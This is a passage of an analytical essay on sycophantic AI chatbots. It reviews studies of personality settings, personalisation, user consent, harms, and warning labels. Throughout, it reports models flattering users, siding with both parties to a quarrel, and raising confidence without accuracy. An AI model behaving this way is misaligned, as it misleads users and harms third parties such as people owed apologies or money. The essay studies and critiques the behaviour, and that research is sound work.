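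Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the difference in error rates. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest scored lower on the knowledge test, so the training had not simply made them less capable. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, but this explained little of the difference. When the experimenters trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold style, the error rate ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals', so retraining alone did not explain the warm models' errors.

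The result does not show that a kind tone must distort a verdict. The models were trained on replies written to be validating as well as empathetic and informal, so they may have learned to validate people's claims along with their feelings. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, though nobody yet knows how well that would work. The models they used are also old by now, and companies may use more careful training. But OpenAI would have to test its assurance that a personality changes only how ChatGPT communicates, and ordinary capability tests would not be enough.

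Settings often work through written instructions as well as training. When Ibrahim and colleagues instructed three of the original models to be warm, accuracy tended to fall, but by less and not as consistently as it did with training. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) also used instructions, comparing four personas of GPT-5.4-mini. The objective persona put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. The supportive one looked for reasons why the user might be right and raised objections gently, and the flattering one put agreement before accuracy. The baseline had no such instructions.

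| Persona | Validates the user | Sides with both parties to the same conflict | Correct after repeated challenges | Correct on neutral questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 50% | 19% | 82% | 53% |
| Baseline | 78% | 25% | 60% | 54% |
| Supportive | 94% | 41% | 45% | 54% |
| Flattering | 94% | 63% | 9% | 54% |

Naveed and Fain presented 1,591 conflicts twice, once from each person's point of view, to measure how often a persona sided with both parties. The supportive and flattering personas validated users equally often, but the flattering one cleared both parties of blame much more often. A chatbot's verdicts can therefore change without a change in how often it validates users. The supportive persona still cleared both parties far more often than the baseline did, although its instructions allowed it to point out mistakes. A user who chose it for its gentleness would also have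 received more favourable verdicts.

Training a chatbot for one setting can also affect its replies to people who did not choose that setting. ChatGPT had a Nerdy personality until OpenAI retired it in March 2026. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how training for this personality rewarded playful metaphors about goblins and other creatures. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but contained two-thirds of its mentions of goblins. During training, these mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in replies without the Nerdy instructions as in replies with them. If training for a friendly personality happened to reward agreement, the chatbot might likewise become more agreeable with people who had chosen Candid.

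### Agreement that nobody chose

Chatbots can also become more agreeable as they learn about a user. MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes a study by MIT and Penn State University researchers in which 38 people used a chatbot in their daily lives for two weeks and sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then compared how five models responded with and without this conversation history. The history made four of the five more agreeable when giving personal advice, and a condensed profile of the user had the largest effect. Some models became more agreeable even after unrelated, computer-generated conversations, so the length of a conversation may matter as well as its content.

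The effect seems to depend on the chatbot's role. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models short descriptions of invented users, with details such as age, education and personality. The models generally became more emotionally validating. They also challenged users' assumptions more often when giving personal advice, but were more open to users' positions in debates. In moral disputes like the woman's, they were more validating but no more likely to accept users' framing or excuse their conduct.

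The two studies suggest different conclusions about the woman's case. An invented character sketch gives a model no information about an existing quarrel, whereas months of her own messages might include a lot about her brother's faults. The study of real conversations is therefore closer to her situation, though it is small.

In May 2026, OpenAI began making ChatGPT's default model more personalised, starting with some paying users, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). OpenAI also warns that saved memories can weaken or override a personality. A user who chose the Candid personality in the spring might therefore find the chatbot less candid by the summer because of what it had stored about them, even if they never agreed to the change and the menu still showed Candid.

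### Whose preference a setting records

People can enjoy a flattering reply and still not want to be someone who hears such replies, much as a smoker can enjoy a cigarette and wish she didn't. The enjoyment is a momentary preference, and the wish is a reflective one. Training on user approval mostly records momentary preferences. A setting could record either, depending on when and how the company asks users to choose.

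Naveed and Fain also measured how people reacted to the four personas. They randomly assigned each of 200 participants to one persona and had them discuss three policy questions with it, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. On a five-point scale, participants gave the objective persona 3.66 for respect and the flattering one 4.47. They were also less satisfied with the objective persona than with any of the others, and trusted it less than they trusted the baseline. The explicitly agreeable personas did no better than the baseline, which already agreed with users a good deal.

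The persona that best kept to correct answers in the benchmark tests was the one people liked least, which is the accuracy-approval gap of the study's title. This does not show that people would have chosen a less accurate chatbot, because they rated conversations about contested policies, not the factual tests, and could not compare personas. Naveed and Fain also cannot tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the chatbot expressed it. If they disliked the way it was expressed, a warmer tone might close the gap without changing the chatbot's judgments.

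The respect ratings are more directly relevant to the split claim. The objective persona had instructions to judge people's claims on their merits, as the indifference account requires, yet people felt less respected by it. Someone can also feel respected by a chatbot that ignores her reasons, so a company cannot show that a setting respects people's judgement by reporting that its users feel respected.

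What people want in the abstract can differ from what they enjoy. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people asked for truthfulness from AI more often than any other value. Some of what people say they want is an aspiration they may not act on, so these answers are not necessarily their reflective preference, and their ratings are not necessarily a lapse from it. Reflection does not always favour bluntness either. A man whose wife has just died might calmly decide that he wants a month of gentle replies.

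Anthropic's constitution accepts the kinds of reliance on Claude that a person "would endorse on reflection". This is a better standard than clicks, but someone has to apply it. If a company guesses what the woman would endorse and overrides her chosen setting, it replaces her judgement with its own. Asking her again at a calmer time would be more respectful. Timing matters because a new ChatGPT personality applies to all of a user's chats, including existing ones. If she chose Friendly on the night of the dinner, it would still shape the replies when she asked for advice on her pension a year later.

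Researchers at MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy are instead pursuing the idea of tuning sycophancy to whatever helps each person make good decisions. Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo, who work with the initiative's director, Sinan Aral, distinguish verbal sycophancy, or flattering or reassuring language, from numerical sycophancy, in which the model moves its answer away from the facts and towards the user's belief. They plan to vary the two separately and measure how far people's opinions shift and how good their decisions are. This should help show whether the harm comes from the language or the altered answer, but the project has not yet reported results.

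The researchers suggest that a nervous new employee might benefit from more verbal encouragement, and an experienced manager from less. That could well be true, but it would make the setting a kind of treatment, and someone other than the person who benefits might choose it. If an employer quietly turned up the encouragement for new staff, those staff might make better decisions without having agreed to the change.

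### What a default can show about consent

Suppose first that a chatbot flatters by default and users can turn the flattery off. Leaving the setting alone is poor evidence of consent, since a user may not know that it exists or that the default flatters. The developer can also change the default without any action by the user. In November 2025 OpenAI made ChatGPT's most widely used model warmer by default. According to its release notes, the company then made the default personality more conversational in January 2026 and its replies more measured in February. Someone who never changed the setting would have encountered three different manners in four months, and could hardly have agreed to each.

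If a chatbot does not flatter by default, a user who wants flattery has to turn it on. Her choice is much better evidence of consent than leaving a flattering default in place, because people who are unaware or indifferent stay with the honest version. But it is evidence only that she wanted what the label described. Someone who switches to "Friendly" has asked for warmth. If the setting also makes the chatbot more likely to take her side, she has not consented to that.

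A company could instead make everyone choose before their first conversation. This would reach users who never open the settings menu, but some would click anything to get past the screen, and the company would then have a record of consent from people who had not thought about the choice. The wording of the options would also strongly influence what people choose. Few would pick "cold" over "supportive", or "tells you what you want to hear" over "honest".

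An unflattering default therefore gives the best evidence, provided users are told what each alternative changes. A company could show them how each setting would answer the same question. If the woman saw the four replies about a stranger's unpaid debt side by side, she would notice that one is kind and another simply takes the borrower's side. If she still chose that one, she could not say she had only asked for a friendlier tone.

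## What the harm consists of and how large it is

If the woman knowingly chose a setting that takes her side, she may have no complaint when the chatbot blames her brother, but the answer could still harm her. Whether it harms her depends on when a mistaken belief sets back a person's interests, and on what she would have heard or done without the flattery.

### When a false belief is a setback

A ninety-year-old retired farmer asks a chatbot whether he sold his land too cheaply forty years ago. The figures he gives show that he did. The chatbot tells him he made a shrewd deal, and he believes it. He tells nobody, changes nothing, and is slightly happier until he dies a month later.

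If every false belief is a setback, the flattery harmed the farmer. This view fits the fact that people want to be right about their own lives, not just pleased with them. But it implies that someone who misremembers the colour of a bus is worse off for it, which is hard to accept. A defender could limit the view to beliefs about important things, but would then have to explain why the price of the land still matters to the farmer when nothing he does depends on it.

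On a more practical view, a false belief harms people only when they act on it, or fail to act because of it. The farmer loses nothing, while the woman loses something if she never rings her brother. Researchers can observe what people do, which makes this view convenient for them. The view is harder to defend if the farmer begins by saying that he wants the truth, however unwelcome. He asked for something he cared about and got an imitation of it, which seems to be a loss even if he never finds out.

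Perhaps a false belief is a setback when the person has a stake in the truth, by the same reasoning Feinberg applies to bad character. The test should be whether the farmer would have chosen beforehand to get an honest answer or a comforting one. It cannot be whether he would be upset to learn the truth, because learning it might hurt even a man who would rather never have known. If he would have chosen honesty, the flattery set back one of his interests, though his better spirits may have made up for it. It is hard to see what he lost if he would have chosen comfort.

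This view best explains the farmer's case, but it complicates the claim that consent cures the wrong and not the harm. A user who calmly chooses a flattering setting gives some evidence that she doesn't mind being wrong about the subjects she had in mind. Her consent may then remove part of the harm along with the wrong, but it can't remove the false belief's effects on other things she cares about, such as her brother's company. So an experiment showing that flattery changes people's beliefs does not show that it harms them, unless every false belief is a setback.

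### Worse off than what

Whether flattery harms someone also depends on the baseline. If a village's only doctor misses a third of the illnesses that a good doctor would catch, his patients are worse off than they would be with a good doctor, but better off than they would be with none. Similarly, a chatbot that helps the woman draw up a repayment plan while assuring her that there is no hurry could leave her worse off than an honest one would, but better off than if she had no chatbot.

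The right comparison depends on who is deciding what. A company that could train the flattery away needs to know how its users would fare with a candid chatbot, while a user deciding whether to ask a chatbot at all needs to know how she would fare without one.

The baseline for measuring harm has to be independent of the woman's rights, such as what would otherwise have happened. If the baseline were what the company owed her, waiving her claim to a candid answer would remove the harm by definition. Counting only wrongful setbacks as harms would have the same effect.

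### Flattery compared with candour

The largest effects come from comparing a flattering chatbot with one that tells people they were wrong. Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four disputes in which the Reddit forum had blamed the poster and GPT-4o had not. They read a reply that either approved of what they had done or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise make amends. The table gives the difference between the flattered group and the other.

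| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, reply in a warm or a neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply said to come from an AI or a person | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In the first and third experiments, the flattered participants also trusted the chatbot 6 to 9% more and were 13% more willing to return to it. A warm style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. This suggests the verdict rather than the tone changed their minds. The flattering replies mentioned the other person less often.

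The experiments had no neutral chatbot, because people often took neutral replies as approval. The gaps in the table may therefore come partly from disapproval humbling one group, as well as from flattery emboldening the other. In the imagined disputes, the forum had judged the poster to be wrong, so extra confidence was probably misplaced. But nobody had judged the real conflicts discussed in the live chats, and Cheng and colleagues had deliberately asked for ambiguous ones with fairly low stakes. Some of those participants may well have been in the right, in which case the disapproving chatbot misled them.

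A later experiment gives some support to the idea that disapproval accounts for part of the gap. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one among 1,099 people considering conflicts. After one conversation, the flattered group did not blame the other person more and was no less able to see that person's point of view. Those outcomes differ from feeling right or wanting to apologise, so the two results can both be true.

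Other experiments measured how well people performed. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, asked 24 students with little experience of machine learning to repair faulty models. Each student worked with two chatbots, one that endorsed their misconceptions and one that corrected them. With the flattering chatbot, the students kept more of their misconceptions and did worse at the task, and 71% noticed no difference between the two chatbots. The comparison somewhat favours the candid chatbot, because a hidden helper model with access to the solutions identified each student's misconceptions for both chatbots. An ordinary candid chatbot would have to identify them without that help.

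On an easier task, the experimenters detected no harm from flattery. Naveed and Fain had 198 people write two emails of complaint and revise them with feedback from one of the four personas. Average final scores, adjusted for differences in the first drafts, differed between personas by less than 0.05 points on a scale from 0 to 5. In the policy discussions, too, people changed their opinions at about the same rate with every persona. But they lost confidence in 14% of discussions with the objective persona, against 4% with the baseline, and whether that helped them depends on whether they were right.

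### Confidence without discovery

Flattery can also mislead people without telling them anything false. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, describe a user who is trying to discover a rule from examples. After each example, a rational user revises her belief in every possible rule:

new belief ∝ old belief × probability of the example if that rule were true.

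A sycophantic chatbot draws its examples from whatever rule the user has proposed, while an unbiased one draws them from the true rule. If the user takes the sycophantic chatbot's examples for unbiased evidence, she will wrongly count them as support for the guess they were drawn from.

Suppose she sees the numbers 2-4-6 and thinks the rule is equally likely to be "even numbers going up by two" or simply "even numbers", which is the true rule. Suppose also that one in ten sequences of even numbers goes up by two. If she proposes the narrow rule, the sycophantic chatbot offers another sequence that fits it, such as 8-10-12. Such a sequence is ten times as likely under the narrow rule, so her confidence in that rule rises from 50% to 91%. An unbiased chatbot would have chosen from all sequences of even numbers, and nine times in ten its choice would have ruled out her guess.

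A user who proposed the true rule would usually see a sequence that confirmed it and ruled out the other. Across both kinds of user, average belief in the true rule stays at exactly 50%, but those who started with the wrong rule become much surer of it.

Batista and Griffiths then gave 557 people this puzzle, with "even numbers" as the true rule. Participants saw three sequences, and after each they guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Among those who saw random even numbers, 29.5% found the rule. With an ordinary version of GPT-5.1, only 5.9% did, close to the 8.4% for a version instructed to confirm people's guesses. Average confidence fell by 57 points with random numbers, but rose by 5 with the ordinary chatbot and by 10 with the confirming one. Most people in every group failed to find the rule, but those who saw random numbers tended to realize they had failed.

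A version explicitly instructed to flatter people, by making them feel intelligent and correct, did no worse than the ordinary one, at 11.8%. The harm seems to come more from the choice of examples than from the praise. The ordinary chatbot may not have chosen its examples to please, since it may have treated each guess as a request to check that guess. The puzzle took about five minutes, and little was at stake. Because every group received examples from the experimenters or a chatbot, the result cannot show whether people would have done better alone.

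A reply to the woman that mentions only her brother's faults works similarly. Each point is true, but it makes her more confident in her verdict even though the unpaid debt is evidence against it.

### Flattery compared with no advice

The best evidence on the other baseline points the opposite way. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave each of 1,510 people in the United States ten decisions from a set of thirty. The decisions included dividing money with a stranger, choosing investments and working out a tax bill, and most carried real payments. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning, then decided without a chat, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

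The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by the study's own measure. Of the considerations it raised, 62% supported the user's initial leaning, and in each of the thirty tasks it on average agreed with users and flattered them. Even so, it moved people away from their leanings. Without a chat, the average choices of people who leaned in opposite directions were about 1.03 standard deviations apart. Chatting with it narrowed that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82% had expected the gap to widen.

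A narrower gap is not in itself a benefit. Someone who leans towards safe investments because losses would keep her awake may do well to stay with her leaning. The evidence of benefit is clearer in the seven tasks with a correct answer, where the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot supplied facts and considerations people had overlooked, and that these outweighed its bias. For example, one participant was leaning towards committing to many tedious counting jobs. The chatbot agreed that more jobs would earn more, but it also worked out that twenty would take 20 to 40 minutes and pay five dollars.

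Added flattery removed this advantage. In the more sycophantic version, 77% of considerations supported the user's leaning, and the gap between the two groups was about as wide as with no chat. People's errors were still somewhat smaller than without a chat, by 0.04 to 0.10 standard deviations depending on the method, but the difference from the ordinary chatbot is uncertain. In the tasks without a correct answer, the more sycophantic chatbot made people more confident in their choices than the ordinary one did, and it also strengthened their confidence in their initial leaning. As in the number puzzle, flattery raised confidence without a matching gain in accuracy.

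This is a serious objection to the assumption that a flattering chatbot leaves its users worse off overall. The study covers thirty decisions instead of one, and it measures choices. But the result may not extend to the woman's quarrel. In a tax problem, a chatbot can give the user a lot of new information. The woman already knows about the debt and the holiday, and the chatbot has only what she tells it, so there is less useful information to outweigh the bias. In the tasks with a moral side, the narrowing was smaller and not statistically significant, although it did not differ reliably from the narrowing in the other tasks. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may do more damage where a person's identity or pride is at stake.

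Chatbots can also do worse than no advice. Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked French adults to hold at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The conversations increased loneliness and depressive feelings, lowered satisfaction with life, and led people to eat more dinners alone. The experiment did not vary flattery, so the cause may be the time spent or the habit of confiding in a machine. Still, even if chatbots improve single decisions, regular personal use may not leave people better off.

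### Flattery over several weeks

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues followed 1,364 people in the United States for three weeks. Participants in three groups each held twelve conversations about personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o. A fourth group had no chatbot. Many of the topics involved a questionable course of action, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone.

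The flattered group reported less satisfaction with their dealings with other people than the neutral group did (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they did not spend less time with others. They also came closer to preferring the chatbot over friends and family for personal advice. The most likely explanation in the data is that participants compared other people with the chatbot. The neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, while in the flattered group the difference was only 0.13.

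A drop of 0.19 points is small, and the researchers had preregistered this outcome only as exploratory. They compared the flattering chatbot with a neutral one, so the result does not show that flattered users were less satisfied than they would have been with no chatbot. Flattery had no detectable effect on users' intellectual humility or on how well other people seemed to understand them. But if the drop is real, it is a harm on almost any view, because most people care whether they find conversations with friends rewarding. Users can suffer this harm without acting on a false belief.

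### What people intend and what they do

Much of this evidence is self-reported. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues measured how willing people said they were to make amends and to return to the chatbot. Satisfaction with other people is also self-reported. The choices in Conlon and Schwardmann's study, the repaired models and the guesses in the number puzzle are behaviour, but none involves a relationship that someone stood to lose.

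The closest evidence of how people behave in a dispute comes from letters that participants wrote to the other person. Cheng and colleagues found that 75% of participants who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault in these letters, compared with 50% of the flattered group. Writing an apology takes more effort than ticking a box, but less than phoning someone to apologise.

People often act on what chatbots tell them. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, studied 2,302 people in Britain. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% reported following its advice, but their well-being did not improve. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* adds that the follow-up came two weeks later, and that the figure was 60% for serious problems and high-stakes recommendations. These figures are self-reported,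 and people do not follow advice blindly. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people adopted moral advice less often when the AI justified it badly. Flattery may escape this check, since a person who is told "you did nothing wrong" can follow that advice by doing nothing.

### Who bears the harm

Flattery has benefits as well as harms for the user. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed Reddit discussions about ChatGPT and found that about 10% expressed positive feelings about its flattery and about 9% expressed serious concern. Some people said its validation had improved their lives. The woman may sleep better after getting her answer, and she may also be two thousand pounds better off if it persuades her that she doesn't need to repay the money soon.

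That gain is her brother's loss, but an experiment that measured only whether flattery left users worse off could count the unpaid debt as a benefit of flattery. The quarrel experiments all collected answers from only one side, so their evidence about the other side is indirect. A fall in willingness to apologise suggests that someone else goes without an apology, but nobody has measured whether that person minds or would have forgiven the user anyway. The harm to the other person does not depend on whether the user cares about the truth, and her consent does not reduce it.

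If her brother also describes the dinner to a chatbot from his side and is told he was right, each of them will be surer that the other should apologise first. All four personas in Naveed and Fain's tests sometimes cleared both parties in this way. Two answers that would each do little damage alone could together prolong the quarrel.

Small effects can also add up. Conlon and Schwardmann report that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026. Suppose that in a given week one in a thousand of them asks about a quarrel in which they were at fault, and that flattery stops one in a hundred of those people from apologising. That would mean 9,000 fewer apologies a week, although hardly any users would notice a difference in their own lives. Benefits add up too. If an ordinary chatbot makes many millions of financial decisions slightly better, the total benefit could be larger than this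 harm, but it would not go to the people who were owed an apology.

An average also doesn't show how a harm is spread. A fall of about 0.2 points in satisfaction could mean that everyone finds their friends a little less rewarding, or that one person in twenty drops by four points while the rest are unaffected. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues found no sign that their main effects were concentrated among people with weak social ties or agreeable personalities, but satisfaction was not one of their main outcomes. The difference matters to someone deciding whether to accept flattery, because a slight but certain loss of satisfaction is a different risk from a small chance of losing a friendship.

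## What warnings change and what they leave in place

The fourth premise of the split claim is that flattery still does harm when people know about it. Psychologists were testing versions of this idea long before modern chatbots. In *Silicon Sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work on a task with a computer. One group received praise they believed was sincere, another received praise they knew had nothing to do with their work, and a third received plain feedback. The people who knew their praise was empty still enjoyed the session more than those given plain feedback, thought better of the computer and rated their own performance more highly. Their answers were much like those of the people who believed the praise.

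With about fourteen people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between believed and disbelieved praise. The task also had low stakes, so participants had no strong reason to discount the praise.

*Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (Chan and Sengupta, 2010) offers an explanation. People read an advertisement in which a shop complimented them, obviously to sell them something. Their considered opinion of the shop took its motive into account, but they also kept a quicker, favourable reaction, which had more effect on how they responded later. If flattery about a quarrel works the same way, the woman could sincerely tell a researcher that the chatbot is biased and still not ring her brother.

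### The warning-label experiment

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of warning labels, reported in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They recruited 2,800 people online and analysed the answers of 2,610. Each participant had been through a dispute like one of four ambiguous examples, such as leaving someone out or getting involved in someone else's business. Participants discussed their own dispute for eight turns with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as reasonable and morally acceptable.

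All participants talked to the same chatbot, and only the banner above the chat differed. One group saw no banner, and another saw a notice that the chatbot was AI and not human. A third saw a warning label saying that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The last group saw the same warning with an added sentence about damage to people's relationships and well-being. The banners stayed on screen throughout the conversation.

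The AI notice had no detectable effect on anything measured. Both warnings slightly lowered people's opinion of the chatbot. The plain warning reduced trust in its moral character by 0.18 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), ratings of its objectivity by 0.11 and people's stated likelihood of returning to it by 0.15. By a common rule of thumb, an effect of 0.2 is small. The longer warning had similar effects and also lowered people's opinion of the quality of the replies. The warnings reduced trust, contrary to the worry that candour might make a chatbot more credible.

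The table gives the effects on how right people felt they were and how willing they were to make amends, again in standard deviations. The 95% interval, in brackets, is the range of true effects that fits the data reasonably well. A helpful label would lower the first number and raise the second.

| Banner | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| AI notice | −0.05 (−0.15 to +0.06) | +0.03 (−0.08 to +0.14) |
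| Warning label | −0.08 (−0.19 to +0.03) | +0.06 (−0.05 to +0.17) |
| Warning label with harms | −0.09 (−0.20 to +0.02) | −0.01 (−0.12 to +0.09) |

None of these effects is statistically significant. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues conclude that labels may offer "a false sense of protection", because people who trust a chatbot less may think it influences them less.

Marvel and Ju (2026) studied political conversations in *Inoculating Citizens against Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. According to Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, Marvel and Ju also found that warning labels did not stop a sycophantic chatbot from making people overconfident.

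### How much benefit the experiment could have missed

Before collecting data, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues chose 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect worth caring about. They would conclude that a label had failed only if its interval excluded a benefit of that size. The longer warning failed on willingness to make amends, where its interval stops at 0.09. The plain warning's result is inconclusive on both outcomes, because its intervals extend to a drop of 0.19 in belief and a rise of 0.17 in willingness to make amends. Their statement that no label meaningfully changed these outcomes is therefore a little too firm.

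A small benefit could also be a noticeable share of the harm. If answers on the seven-point scales had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best estimate is that the plain warning lowered how right people felt by 0.12 points, and the largest drop inside the interval is just under 0.3. When Cheng and colleagues compared flattering and disapproving chatbots in a similar live chat, the gap in how right people felt was 1.04 points. On these figures, the warning would have removed about 12% of the effect, with an upper limit of 27%. For willingness to make amends, where the gap was 0.49 points, the best estimate is about 18% and the upper limit is about half.

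These percentages are only illustrations. The two experiments recruited different people, and disapproval may account for some of the gap that Cheng and colleagues found. The warning-label experiment had no candid chatbot for comparison, so it cannot show the true share. It also measured how right people felt after the chat but not before, so a participant who had been certain for years and ignored the chatbot would look the same in the data as one whom the chatbot had just convinced.

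The paper's title also draws a sharper contrast between perceptions that shift and influence that does not than the results support. The plain warning lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and participants' belief that they were right by 0.08. Only the drop in objectivity is statistically significant, but the two are nearly the same size, and both are small. Someone who believed that a chatbot would validate her even when she was wrong would have little reason to call it objective. Most participants apparently absorbed little of the warning or doubted that it applied to their conversation. The paper does not report asking whether they remembered the banner.

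This limits what the experiment can show about the split claim, which concerns a user who understands that the chatbot flatters and agrees to it. Many of these participants may have been more like someone who clicks past a notice, and none of them chose to be flattered.

### Disclosures that did reduce a chatbot's influence

Two experiments from the summer and autumn of 2026 had better results, using chatbots designed to change people's political opinions. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) assigned each of 1,500 UK adults one of 60 policies. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot for two to six turns, and rated it again. The experimenters presented the chatbot as outreach from a campaign for the policy. They instructed it to persuade people with facts and evidence, without revealing that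 it was trying to persuade them.

One group of participants saw no disclosure. A second saw a prominent label in the European Union's official design that marked the content as AI-generated. A third saw the same label on a card that also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its purpose.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without any disclosure, 13.1 points with the AI label and 6.3 points with the instructions. The experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of the AI label greater than 3.7 points in either direction. Of the people who saw only the AI label, 97.8% remembered it afterwards, but it had told them nothing new. In every group, 98 to 99% knew that they had been talking to an AI, and 29.5% of the people who saw no label remembered seeing one. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required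 providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with a chatbot, but knowing this seems to give them little protection against influence.

Participants who had read the instructions were more aware afterwards that someone had tried to persuade them. They reported arguing back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier. They also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable than participants given only the AI label did, and supported stronger penalties against it.

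That last finding is awkward for anyone who expects disclosure to settle a grievance. On the covert-influence account, the campaign wronged the warned participants least, because it had hidden nothing from them, yet they judged it most harshly. But the card told them that the chatbot had orders to hide its purpose, and people can condemn a failed attempt, just as someone who catches a pickpocket's hand in her bag may still call the police. The unwarned participants had just as much to complain about but did not know it.

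Orchinik and Rand (2026) used a more general warning in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. They warned that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can have motives beyond informing people, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. In one study, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In another, 1,216 discussed one of fifteen political questions with Grok 4.5.

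Across both studies, warnings reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48.1%, with an interval from 36.8% to 59.5%. The general warning alone reduced it by 45.9%. Some participants in the Grok study also learned which way the chatbot would argue, but this made no detectable difference. The warnings did not significantly lower trust in generative AI overall, so people seem to have become warier of these conversations but not of the technology as a whole.

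### Comparing the size of the effects

The percentage by which a warning reduces a chatbot's influence depends on how much influence there was to begin with. A warning that halves a small influence can therefore have the same absolute effect as one that leaves a larger influence almost unchanged. Without a warning, attitudes in the studies by Orchinik and Rand moved by an average of 8.4 points out of 100, and the warnings reduced that movement by about two points when the studies were pooled on that scale. If opinions varied as widely as they did in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, where 3.7 points equalled 0.15 standard deviations, then two points is about 0.08 standard deviations. This matches the best estimate for the plain flattery warning, whose effect was not statistically significant.

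Part of the contrast may therefore come from what the experimenters measured. Orchinik and Rand asked for people's views before and after the conversation, so they could detect smaller changes. Flattery also seems to have a larger effect to begin with. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, the gap that Cheng and colleagues found in how right people felt would be about 0.7 standard deviations, roughly twice the movement in the political studies. A warning that reduced both effects by the same amount would then remove a much smaller share of flattery's effect.

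The 8.4 points probably overstate how much the chatbots persuaded participants. The chatbots argued against the view of every participant who had a clear one. People who give an extreme answer often give a milder one when asked again, even if nothing has happened in between, and that shift would count as persuasion here. The warnings may therefore have removed more than half of the real influence.

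None of this explains away the effect of disclosing the chatbot's instructions, which reduced persuasion by 0.25 standard deviations. That is a larger benefit than any within the intervals for the flattery warnings. Either flattery is harder to resist than argument, or people learned something more useful from the disclosure card than from the warning labels.

### Why flattery may be harder to resist

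When a chatbot argues against someone's opinion, a warning prompts her to use some of the reasons she already knows for her view. The woman who has just heard that her brother was at fault would instead have to make his case against herself. She also has no visible sign that the chatbot is influencing her, because it is strengthening a view she already leaned toward.

The evidence that disclosure works by helping people defend opinions they already hold is mixed. Orchinik and Rand's chatbots mostly argued against people, which fits this explanation. Marvel and Ju's result also fits, because it suggests that warnings can fail in political conversations too when the chatbot agrees with the user. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot argued for its assigned policy whether or not participants supported it, so disclosure should have done more for opponents of the policy than for supporters.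 They found no sign that disclosure's effect depended on people's initial support, though the outcomes they name are anger and arguing back, not the change in attitude. Giving a supporter new facts about a policy is also different from flattering her.

People may be poor judges of how far a conversation has moved them. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports an experiment with spoken conversations in which some versions of a chatbot argued for a position and some were sycophantic. Sycophancy made people feel that the chatbot shared their views, especially when the chatbot was arguing for a position. People's ratings of how persuasive it had been did not follow the measured changes in their opinions. A user who has been warned about flattery may therefore misjudge whether it is working on her.

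Another explanation is that flattery works by making people feel understood, and that a label does not change that feeling. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, people who talked to a flattering chatbot came to feel nearly as well understood by it as by other people. In the warning-label experiment, none of the banners reduced how understood, validated and cared for participants felt. They could have learned that the chatbot was biased and still felt that someone was taking their side.

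But that result is weaker support than it seems. Participants rated whether the chatbot had made them feel validated and affirmed, which it had been instructed to do. Even a participant who recognized all of it as flattery could truthfully give a high rating. The results of Cheng and colleagues also suggest that the effect comes from the chatbot's verdict rather than its warmth. Feeling understood may better explain why people return to a flattering chatbot than why they believe it.

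People may also accept the warning but think their own praise was earned. The label in the experiment said that the chatbot might agree with participants even when they were wrong, so someone who is sure she was right will read it as a warning for other people. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues point to research on the third-person effect, in which people accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. Flattery is also hard to notice. The students who repaired faulty models in the study by Bo and colleagues rated the flattering and candid chatbots about equally helpful and reliable.

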